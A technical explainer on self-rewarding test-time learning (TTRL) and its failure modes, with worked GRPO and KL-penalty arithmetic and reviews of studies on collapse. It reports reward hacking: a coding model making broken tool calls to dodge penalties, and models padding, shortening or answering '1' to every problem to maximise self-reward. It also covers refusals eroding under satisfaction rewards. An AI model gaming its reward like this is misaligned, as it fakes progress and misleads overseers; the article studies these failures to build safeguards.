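# Safeguards against drift in self-rewarding test-time learning

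## What is self-rewarding test-time learning, and what counts as drift?

Self-rewarding test-time learning updates a language model while it is in use. The model receives questions without answers and generates several responses to each. A scoring rule rates the responses using only the model's own outputs or judgements. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which rewards a response when its final answer is the most common one among the model's responses to that question.

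Developers finish training most language models before serving them to users, and the weights then stay fixed. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, normally happens during this training and relies on a check outside the model, such as a known answer to a maths problem or tests that a generated program must pass. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to continue training where no such check exists, or where people cannot grade responses as fast as models produce them. Self-reward avoids the need for checked answers, but it removes the assurance that a higher reward means a better answer. A model that keeps updating on such rewards can reinforce its mistakes or lose abilities it had at the start.

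### One TTRL step on one question

Researchers call the model being updated the policy. Given a prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. A rollout is one response sampled from that distribution.

Suppose TTRL is given the question "How many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" The right answer is 46 (33 multiples of 3, plus 19 multiples of 5, minus the 6 multiples of 15 counted twice), but TTRL has no access to it. The policy samples eight rollouts with enough randomness that they differ, and a small program extracts the final answer from each. Suppose five rollouts end in 46, two end in 52 because they don't subtract the overlap, and one ends in 47 because it includes 100.

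The majority answer, 46, becomes the pseudo-label, an answer the algorithm treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The five rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The agreement rate, the share of rollouts giving the most common answer, is 5/8.

Next comes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. Its score, the advantage, is

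advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Here the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. Each of the five agreeing rollouts therefore has an advantage of 0.375 ÷ 0.484, or about +0.77, and each of the other three has −0.625 ÷ 0.484, or about −1.29. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update then adjusts the weights to make the tokens (word fragments) in the agreeing rollouts more probable and those in the other three less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

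The form of GRPO that Yang and colleagues give restrains this movement in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value before the update. A penalty also discourages the model from departing from a reference policy, usually a saved copy of the model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's new and old probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the original model answered "46" half the time and the updated one does so 90% of the time, the divergence (counting only "46" and "anything else") is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

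The calculation does not depend on 46 being correct. If five rollouts had forgotten the overlap and two had got the sum right, 52 would have become the pseudo-label, and the update would have pushed the model away from the correct answer just as strongly. When all eight rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the vote. The next step samples from the changed policy, so the votes shift along with the model, and repeated updates tend to concentrate probability on whatever answer the model already favoured.

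### The original results

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method and tested it on four benchmarks: AIME 2024 and AMC (American school mathematics competitions), MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They voted over 64 rollouts per question and trained on 32 of them, with 10 passes through the questions for MATH-500, 30 for AMC and 80 for AIME. These are test-time results because the model adapted to the same questions it was then scored on, without seeing their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct responses before and after training.

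| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
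| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A model that learns from its own majority vote can become more accurate than that vote was at the start, because the vote improves as the model does. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. On MATH-500, the learning curve of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was close to that of the same model trained on the true answers.

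Part of the explanation is what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began on AIME, its majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Its answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of responses, so even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most of the wrong answers differed from it and correctly received zero reward. This protection lasts only while errors stay scattered. In the divisibility example, with five votes for 52, two for 46 and one for 47, only one of the eight rewards is correct.

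Some of the gain may also have come from something other than better mathematics. Before adaptation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle one, whereas a model that lacked mathematical skill would be expected to do better on the easier problems. Its responses averaged over 2,100 tokens on both levels, against a cap of 3,072. After TTRL, responses on the easiest level averaged 624 tokens and accuracy there rose to 71.2%. The model was probably losing marks by rambling, which TTRL taught it to stop doing. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also notes that even random rewards can help some base models. Still, accuracy on the hardest level rose from 22.3% to 39.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive reasoning training, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

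The method failed in some cases from the start. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, and runs with an unsuitable temperature (the setting for randomness in sampling) or batch size never stabilized. Zuo and colleagues attributed other failures to a lack of prior knowledge, because a model's votes carry little information when it knows too little about a subject.

### Other ways for a model to reward itself

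Voting requires answers that a program can compare. *ECHO* (2026) distinguishes it from confidence-based rewards, which are calculated from the model's output statistics. One such reward favours low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A model split evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that favours an answer nine to one has 0.33, so this reward encourages the model to be decisive. Self-certainty, a related reward, measures how far the model's predictions for each next token are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Neither reward involves comparing final answers, so both can be used on free text, but they reward a confident wrong answer as much as an equally confident correct one.

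A third source is the model's own grading. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to health advice and research questions, where two good responses may be worded completely differently and a vote could reward an omission that most responses share. For each question, a frozen copy of the starting model writes a rubric, a list of specific criteria. Another frozen copy judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the probability it assigns to "pass" rather than "fail" becomes the score. GRPO then trains the model on these scores instead of votes. The rubric changes as new responses come in, dropping criteria that no longer separate good responses from bad. When adapting at test time to a fixed set of prompts, SERPO raised scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, by up to 20.63 points.

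### Three regimes of use

The damage a bad reward can do depends on how long its effects stay in the weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) separates methods that reset the model after each episode from those that carry changes forward. It also separates methods that collect their questions in advance from those that answer questions as they arrive. For language models, these distinctions give three regimes.

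- **One task, then discard.** The system updates a copy of the model on a single task, takes the answer and restores the original weights. An error made on one task cannot spread to the next.
- **A fixed batch.** All the questions are available beforehand, and the model goes through them many times before anyone uses its answers. The TTRL and rubric experiments above both belong here.
- **Continuous updating.** Questions arrive in a stream, the model answers each one as it comes, and every change carries over to later users.

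Niu and colleagues regard adapting to a changing stream of data without resets as the hardest case, because wrong pseudo-labels accumulate and new learning overwrites old. Small or closely related batches increase the risk of collapse. Much of their evidence comes from image classifiers, which are far smaller than language models, so it is better evidence that language models may face this risk than of how large the risk is. Zuo and colleagues left streaming data to future work, so their experiments don't show whether the gains on a fixed batch would hold for a model in continuous use.

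### What products do

In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described the weights of frontier models as fixed once deployed; what looks like a chatbot's memory of a user is stored in a separate database. In June, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* criticised laboratories for still discarding what their models could learn in deployment. Google Research publicised a "sleep" method on 27 October 2026. The model periodically goes offline, moves recent material into its long-term weights and then trains on examples it has generated itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes this as research that Google may or may not ship.

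The closest example of continuous updating in a real product comes from the company that makes the Cursor code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version of Composer, Cursor's coding model, as often as every five hours. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. But the reward comes from how users respond rather than the model's own evaluation of its output, and Composer's developers test each new version before release. None of these accounts describes using TTRL, or any other self-reward, to update a publicly deployed model.

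Composer's history shows how quickly a gap in the reward can lead to an unwanted habit. The developers at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making a broken call, and it began to do so on tasks it was likely to get wrong. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

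### Four kinds of drift

Every update changes the model, and much of that change is intended. Drift is change that the operators did not want, that accumulates over updates, and that the self-reward does not penalise. In the extreme case, called collapse, accuracy or variety falls sharply while the self-reward is near its maximum.

**Wrong answers get reinforced.** The model grows more confident in a mistake because the mistake wins the majority vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of a wrong vote. One is an unlucky sample, which more rollouts correct. The other is a model that already favours the wrong answer, in which case more rollouts make a wrong vote more likely. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. By their bound,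 the vote is wrong at least 73% of the time with 65 rollouts and over 99% of the time with 257.

In a **collapse onto few answers**, the model's responses lose their variety, whether or not the remaining answers are right. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that rewards based on entropy and self-certainty tend to lead to this collapse, with progress levelling off as the signal comes to reinforce itself. Under a majority vote, a model that gave the same answer to every question would receive full reward each time.

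**Loss of other abilities.** A model can lose some abilities as it learns others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In early TTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on other benchmarks after adapting to one. But those benchmarks also tested reasoning, so they don't show much about its translation or factual recall.

**Change in safety behaviour or values.** The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a model's refusals of harmful requests are stored in the same weights as its skills, with no barrier between them. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal usually have honest reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though no one has attacked it. A reward based on a vote on maths answers does not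 measure refusals either, so it would not detect their loss.

Seven safeguards recur in the research, aimed at different parts of this list.

| Safeguard | How it works | Drift it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty to a frozen reference | Charges the policy for KL divergence from the original model | Collapse; loss of abilities; change in safety behaviour |
| Frozen or separate judge | Takes scoring away from the model under update | Wrong answers reinforced; collapse |
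| Verified rewards | Adds rewards from known answers, program runs or proof checkers | Wrong answers reinforced; collapse |
| Confidence filter | Skips or down-weights questions with doubtful votes | Wrong answers reinforced |
| Update budget | Caps steps, problems, parameters or distance moved in advance | All four |
| Held-out check | Scores the model on known answers kept out of the updates | Any kind that the test questions cover |
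| Rollback | Restores an earlier saved version of the weights | All four, after detection |

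## Why does a model that grades itself drift?

Under TTRL, each update makes the leading answer more likely to win the next vote. Every safeguard has to interrupt this loop. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly one update favours the leading answer, then uses long training runs to test where repeated updates lead.

### One update

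The calculation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where β is the price of moving away from the reference. For a fixed reward, the solution has a simple form. Take each response's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

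A vote gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The multiplier is therefore e^(1/β) for responses that end in the majority answer and 1 for all the others. If the majority answer had probability p before the update, its probability under the best policy is

p* = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds of an answer are the probability that the model gives it divided by the probability that it doesn't. The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct.

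Suppose β is about 1.44, which makes the multiplier 2. On some question, the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The odds of the leading wrong answer start at 2 to 3. One full update doubles them to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. The probability rises to 73% after a second update and to over 95% after five. The right answer falls from 30% to 21% after one update and to about 2% after five.

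These gains compound because each update uses the latest policy as its reference. A KL penalty against a fixed copy of the original model would pull the policy back more strongly the further it moved away.

Practical values of β are much smaller than 1.44. He and colleagues tried 0.005, which gives a multiplier of e^200 and would make the leading answer practically certain if the policy jumped straight to p*. In real training, one gradient update moves the policy only part of the way towards p*. The vote determines the direction of that move, and the learning rate and similar settings largely determine how fast the policy changes.

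### Many updates

He and colleagues prove that under two assumptions the probability of the majority answer goes to 1:

- The majority answer to the question stays the same throughout.
- Every update raises that answer's probability.

The second assumption, as first stated, is slightly too weak, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off at, say, 60%. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least some minimum fraction η of the distance to p*. Each update then eventually multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − p, by at most 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). In the example above, updates that covered the full distance would eventually halve the gap each time, while updates that covered a tenth of the distance would cut it by about 5%.

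In the limit, every answer except the majority answer has probability zero. Responses that reach the majority answer through different reasoning keep their original relative probabilities, so in theory the model's reasoning keeps some variety.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time. Each vote used 1,024 rollouts, so sampling luck hardly mattered. The leading answers' share of responses rose from 7% to 15% at the start to 80% to 91% after 20 updates and at least 98.5% after 50. The leading answer never changed. In a second experiment, the reward was the model's confidence in its own response, and the model trained on each of 25 problems separately, for 100 passes. Its preferred answer changed on three problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, training only strengthened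 the model's existing preference.

Each of these runs involved a single question. In an ordinary run, updates for many questions change the same weights, so learning on one question can alter the vote on another and break the first assumption. This interaction can greatly improve or worsen the results.

The theorem also covers only voting. For confidence-based rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof that the same feedback occurs if a reward is higher for responses to which the model already assigns higher probability. Self-certainty does not fit this pattern, but they argue informally that it also concentrates the distribution. In their abstract, they say that all such methods converge towards a sharper version of the model's initial distribution, which is more than they prove.

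### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

If the first majority tends to perpetuate itself, a lot depends on whether it is right. Wang and colleagues separate the two sources of error, an unlucky sample and a model that favours the wrong answer, in a short formula. Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts, m. Let B equal 1 if the answer the model favours is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the vote, through sampling luck, goes against the answer the model favours. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

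U = B + (1 − 2B) × V.

When the model favours the right answer, U equals V, and the label is wrong only through bad luck. When the model favours the wrong answer, U equals 1 − V, and the label is right only through good luck. If each rollout is right with probability ρ, the luck term obeys

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

so it shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows.

Now suppose the model is right 30% of the time, so a single rollout gives the wrong label 70% of the time. With 33 rollouts, the bound on V is e^(−2.64), or about 7%, so the label is wrong at least 92.9% of the time. With 65 rollouts, it is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. The exact binomial probabilities are higher, at 99.2% and 99.96%. If the model were right 70% of the time, 33 rollouts would give a wrong label less than 1% of the time.

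Over a set of questions, more rollouts bring the error rate closer to the share of questions on which the model favours a wrong answer, but not below it except by luck. More questions of the same kind don't help either, because this share remains a separate term in Wang and colleagues' bound on the error of a model trained on the labels. They derive that bound for direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, but the arithmetic of the vote is the same under GRPO.

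Low accuracy is often less damaging when a question has many possible answers than when it has two, because the right answer can win with much less than half the votes. For example, a right answer that appears in 30% of rollouts beats 70 different wrong answers that appear in 1% each. The vote picks a wrong answer when that answer is more common than the right one, which tends to happen on questions where one particular mistake is easy to make.

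The rollouts don't reveal which questions these are. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it produces the same mixture of responses, vote counts and agreement rates whether A or B is correct, so no calculation on those responses can separate the two cases. A high agreement rate shows only that the same answer would probably win another vote. Knowing that agreement usually goes with correctness on questions of this kind requires checked answers to other questions. Wang and colleagues therefore aim their method only at sampling noise.

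Information from outside the model can correct an error that the model's own votes reinforce. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round under test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), and how a check with an external tool corrects it.

### Rise and fall in long runs

The fullest records of the loop come from ordinary training on large datasets. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style maths problems. By default they used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and they measured accuracy on separate problems from AIME and AMC. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the self-reward kept rising. When they combined all the settings that had delayed the fall, the model still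 collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The model collapsed much sooner in some settings. Normally it voted on 64 problems and made one update from all of them. When He and colleagues split this into 64 updates of one problem each, the model collapsed within 20 steps. They blame stale rewards, since the later updates in each batch relied on votes from an earlier version of the policy. In an extreme version of this test, the model voted on 1,024 problems at the start, then made 1,024 updates on those fixed labels. The self-reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero.

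The model also collapsed sooner with more rollouts. With 32 per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result that more rollouts make a vote more reliable, because a more reliable vote picks the model's most common answer more consistently, even when that answer is wrong. Small votes sometimes pick a different answer, which may slow the feedback.

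The starting model mattered too. In runs with majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept more than 80% of its individual rewards correct throughout. He and colleagues conclude that settings affect when collapse happens, not whether it does. Most of their runs fit that conclusion, but applying it to a model like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B means extrapolating beyond the training they did.

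### What the model learns instead

A self-reward can rise without the answers improving, and the reasons depend on its formula. He et al. tuned and compared five rewards on the same model and dataset, again in ordinary training. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass. The other three failed in more specific ways.

One self-assigned reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token has a probability below 1, so it lowers the score. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores less than 0.00003. The model therefore learned to write very short answers.

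The remaining two rewards were based on entropy. One used the spread of the model's predictions at each token, and the other used the probability of the tokens it chose. Both average over the response, so length alone brings no penalty. Predictable text improves the average, and a phrase is very easy to predict once it has appeared several times, so the model padded its responses with repetition.

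Voting on final answers avoids both of these shortcuts, but a longer run exposed another. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also used ordinary training, running Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem. Accuracy on three held-out competition sets roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training on the true answers eventually achieved. Then the self-reward jumped towards its maximum. At the same point, the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty, and accuracy collapsed.

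By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with 1, with meaningless fragments of text before or after it. Before training, the model had begun a sensible solution when asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8). After training, its whole response was "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7B model collapsed on an easier set of 12,000 problems when training went beyond two passes.

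The sharpening theorem predicts that the model will settle on each question's initial majority answer, but 1 cannot have been the initial majority answer to most of 17,000 different problems. The first assumption must therefore have failed. Always answering 1 and always answering correctly both earn the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model ends up with the constant answer when that is easier to learn than real mathematics. This single rule covers every question, and the model keeps earning rewards for it across a large supply of new problems.

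Sharpening does harm only on questions where the model's preferred answer was wrong, while a shortcut like this one also replaces correct answers. The two can also have different effects on the entropy of the model's output. Sharpening lowers it, but Shafayat and colleagues found very high entropy after the collapse, because the reward did not constrain the text around the final answer.

### Does the same thing happen at test time?

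Shafayat and colleagues also adapted their model to the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse. Once nearly all the rollouts on every problem agreed, the advantages went to zero and learning stopped. They attribute the lack of collapse to the small number of problems. However, Wang and colleagues recorded several collapses at test time, some on sets of the same size.

Wang and colleagues adapted five small models to six benchmarks for a preset number of passes, then scored each model's final version rather than its best. This matters because someone without the answers can't tell which version was best. TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. RENT, which rewards low entropy, collapsed in 11.

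One of the TTRL failures shows the loop clearly. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began with an accuracy of 0.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, so almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong. The agreement rate rose steadily towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose on AIME, but TTRL also reduced its accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not class that run as a collapse.

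### How can it beat its own vote?

Despite these failures, self-rewarding methods have also produced large gains. *CoRE* (2026), which proposes a refinement of majority voting, reports that plain majority-vote TTRL raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark pairs.

The original experiments showed that a model's single responses can become more accurate than the vote that first trained it. With 32 samples per question, He and colleagues estimated the original vote's accuracy at 38.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 49.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With 1,024 samples, the figures were 37.3% and 50.8%. Going beyond 32 samples therefore gained almost nothing, as Wang and colleagues' analysis would predict once most of the sampling noise has gone. After TTRL, the average accuracy of single responses was 48.9% for the smaller model and 68.1% for the larger.

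He and colleagues give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but this is probably a mistake. Zuo and colleagues report exactly these scores for the same two models on AMC, and much lower ones on AIME 2024. The untrained models' scores also fit AMC much better. The comparison between the vote and the trained model still holds if the scores for both come from AMC.

The trained models did better than the original vote, which would have been impossible if every question had kept its original majority answer, as the theorem assumes. The majority answer to some questions must therefore have changed from wrong to right. This probably happened because the model uses the same weights for every question, so strengthening a method on a problem where its vote is right can help it on another where its vote was wrong.

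Learning from one question can also worsen the model's answers to others. Wang and colleagues followed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as it adapted to MATH-500. It learned to solve some problems that the initial vote had got wrong, but it still solved only about 90% of those the vote had got right. When a correct answer loses its majority, it also loses its reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to detect this danger in individual problems.

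He et al. take the higher scores as evidence that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems than before. The comparison can't establish that, because a vote fails on any question where a wrong answer is more common, even if the model finds the right answer in one attempt out of ten. Training that makes the right answer the usual one is useful, but the model could already find that answer. To show a broader range, the trained model would have to solve questions that the original model never solved in a very large number of attempts.

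Part of the gain may also come from the model rambling less. When Shafayat and colleagues compared a vote after adaptation with a vote before it, they found a noticeable but fairly small improvement. That comparison is more relevant to a user who would have taken a vote anyway.

### When wrong labels help

Training on wrong labels can improve a model's answers to other questions. He and colleagues picked six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, again using the model's confidence in its own response as the reward. In every case the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. The same two had changed from wrong to right in the earlier set of 25, where the model's most confident response was already usually correct. The model could get both right just by becoming more decisive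 in general.

A larger test used majority voting on 32 DAPO problems, chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. The model cannot have learned the right answers from those labels, but it may have learned to finish its responses, format them properly or commit to its strongest line of reasoning. All of these carry over to problems where that reasoning is sound.

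This makes wrong labels less harmful to a model's general ability than one might expect, at least in a short run on a few problems. It is less reassuring at test time, because the model is usually training on the questions somebody wants answered. On the 32 training problems, the model's answers increasingly converged on wrong ones.

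## How far does a penalty for departing from the original model hold back drift?

In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, the model ended up answering every problem with 1 even though it had trained with a small KL penalty throughout. GRPO's usual form already includes such a penalty, so it is among the easiest safeguards to switch on. How much it restrains a self-rewarding model depends mainly on which copy of the model serves as the reference and on β, the weight given to the penalty.

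### Frozen and refreshed references

The objective is again the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. When a majority vote sets the reward, the optimal policy's odds of giving the majority answer are e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds.

If the majority answer starts at 40% and β is 0.5, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, which raises the odds from 2:3 to about 4.9:1, a probability of 83%. If the reference is a frozen copy of the original model, 83% is a ceiling, because further updates have the same target policy as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote.

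If the algorithm instead refreshes the reference after each full round, the next round starts with the majority answer at 83% and multiplies its odds by 7.4 again. The majority answer reaches 97% after two rounds and over 99.9% after five. Refreshing the reference limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

The choice between a frozen and a refreshed reference matters most when the majority answer is wrong. If the right answer starts in 30% of rollouts, the frozen reference leaves it in 8%, or about one in 12. After five rounds with a refreshed reference, it appears in about one in 29,000. A later vote or checker could still find the right answer with the frozen reference, but hardly ever with the refreshed one.

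Resetting the reference occasionally gives a result between these two. Each reset allows the odds to grow by another factor of e^(1/β), so a single reset in the example raises the ceiling from 83% to 97%. Scheduled resets therefore preserve a ceiling only if their number is limited.

### The price of collapse

A frozen reference holds the policy back only if the penalty's weight, β, is large enough. If the policy collapses, moving all its probability onto an answer that started at probability p, the KL divergence of the new answer distribution from the old one is ln(1/p). For p = 0.4, that is 0.92 nats. With β at 0.005, the penalty is only 0.0046, while the average reward rises by 0.6.

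The penalty stays small even for an unlikely answer, because the logarithm grows slowly. If an answer had a probability of one in a thousand under the original model, always giving it adds 6.9 nats of divergence. At the same β, that is a penalty of 0.035, while the reward rises by almost 1. This helps to explain why a small penalty did not prevent the constant answer in Shafayat and colleagues' run. The total divergence in that run was higher than ln(1/p), because the text around the answer had also changed.

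With β between 0.001 and 0.005, a common range, the best policy is therefore almost completely collapsed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-regularised optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but the probabilities can be too small for those answers ever to be sampled in practice. With β at 0.005 and a majority answer that starts at 40%, all the other answers together keep a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷.

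Published values of the penalty coefficient β are hard to compare because programs normalise the penalty differently. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of contributions from its tokens, but many programs report the average per token or use it as the penalty. If a program subtracts β times that average from a single reward for the whole response, the effective β for a 1,000-token response is a thousandth of the nominal value. If the program also averages the reward term over the same tokens, the length cancels out.

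It can be unclear whether a reported divergence is per token or for whole responses. When He and colleagues trained on votes for 32 problems, agreement approached 100%, yet the reported divergence reached only 0.057 nats after 600 steps. This is almost certainly an average per token, because a whole-response divergence that small would require the original model to have agreed with itself about 94% of the time before training.

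### A small penalty in long runs

He et al. tested the penalty in their ordinary training runs on about 17,000 problems. With majority voting, a penalty weight (β) of 0.005 produced small early gains and delayed collapse by about 40 steps. It also made training more variable, and the reference model took up extra memory. They judged the benefit too small to justify these drawbacks.

Results for the confidence-based rewards were similar. With a penalty, the two entropy rewards gained slightly in accuracy but still collapsed, as did the reward based on the probability of the whole response. Self-certainty did not collapse, but this is weak evidence for the penalty because self-certainty had also lasted a full pass through the data without one.

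*Two is better than one* (2026) tested a more selective penalty, KL-Cov, in training with a self-certainty reward. KL-Cov applies only to the tokens that contribute most to falling entropy. It doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B at step 160, but the model still collapsed after step 200.

The same penalty, KL-Cov, made a large difference when the reward combined self-certainty with a vote. On one benchmark, accuracy with the penalty peaked at 73.0% and was still 64.9% at step 340. Without it, accuracy peaked at 73.2% and then fell to 1.1%. A penalty may therefore slow drift under a better reward even when it can't make a poor reward work.

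He et al. explain their result by saying that the self-reward sharpens the model's output distribution while the penalty pulls it back toward the original model's, so training oscillates instead of settling. They add that such penalties suit fixed rewards but cannot stabilise a system whose rewards change with the policy.

The calculation above suggests a simpler reason: at a β of 0.005, the penalty is far too weak to balance the reward. Even when the majority answer has risen from 40% to 99%, the penalty's pull is only about 2.5% as strong as the reward's push. A penalty this weak would delay collapse briefly but not prevent it, even with no oscillation. Collapse doesn't require a changing reward either, since the best policy for a fixed vote at this β is just as collapsed.

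Oscillation may still account for the extra variance, because the calculation covers only the average push. A run with β near 1 would help separate the explanations. It should still collapse if changing rewards were the main problem, but level off if β was too small.

In theory, even a tiny penalty should preserve behaviour that the reward ignores, such as wording and style, because responses with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities under the best policy. In practice, the penalty may be too weak to correct random changes from training, which would fit the meaningless text that Shafayat and colleagues' model produced. The penalty also covers only the prompts used in the updates, so if training on maths changes how the model translates or refuses requests, the algorithm does not penalise that change.

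### Where the penalty enters the update

GRPO alters this balance because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty undivided. For a vote in which the majority answer has probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that dividing the rewards by this number has the same effect as multiplying β by it.

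The effective coefficient therefore shrinks as the majority answer becomes more probable. It is 0.5β when that answer has a probability of 50%, 0.3β at 90%, and 0.1β at 99%. If every rollout in a group gives the same answer, only the penalty acts. But if even one rollout gives a different answer, the division magnifies the reward difference and the update pushes the model back towards the majority answer.

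Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's penalty behaves differently from the KL divergence in the objective. The KL divergence weights each answer's log-ratio by the new policy's probabilities, so an answer that the policy has dropped adds almost nothing to the total. Once the policy has converged, GRPO's penalty in effect uses the reference model's probabilities as the weights. It therefore rises without limit, though slowly, as the new policy's probability for any of the reference model's answers approaches zero.

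Applied to a vote with very large groups, their equations say that the policy settles where

p − p₀ = √(p(1 − p)) ÷ β,

with p₀ the majority answer's probability under a frozen reference. This leaves out clipping. The table compares the result with the plain objective for an answer that starts at 40%.

| β | Plain objective | GRPO with division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 64% |
| 1 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 93% |
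| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 99.94% |
| 0.005 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

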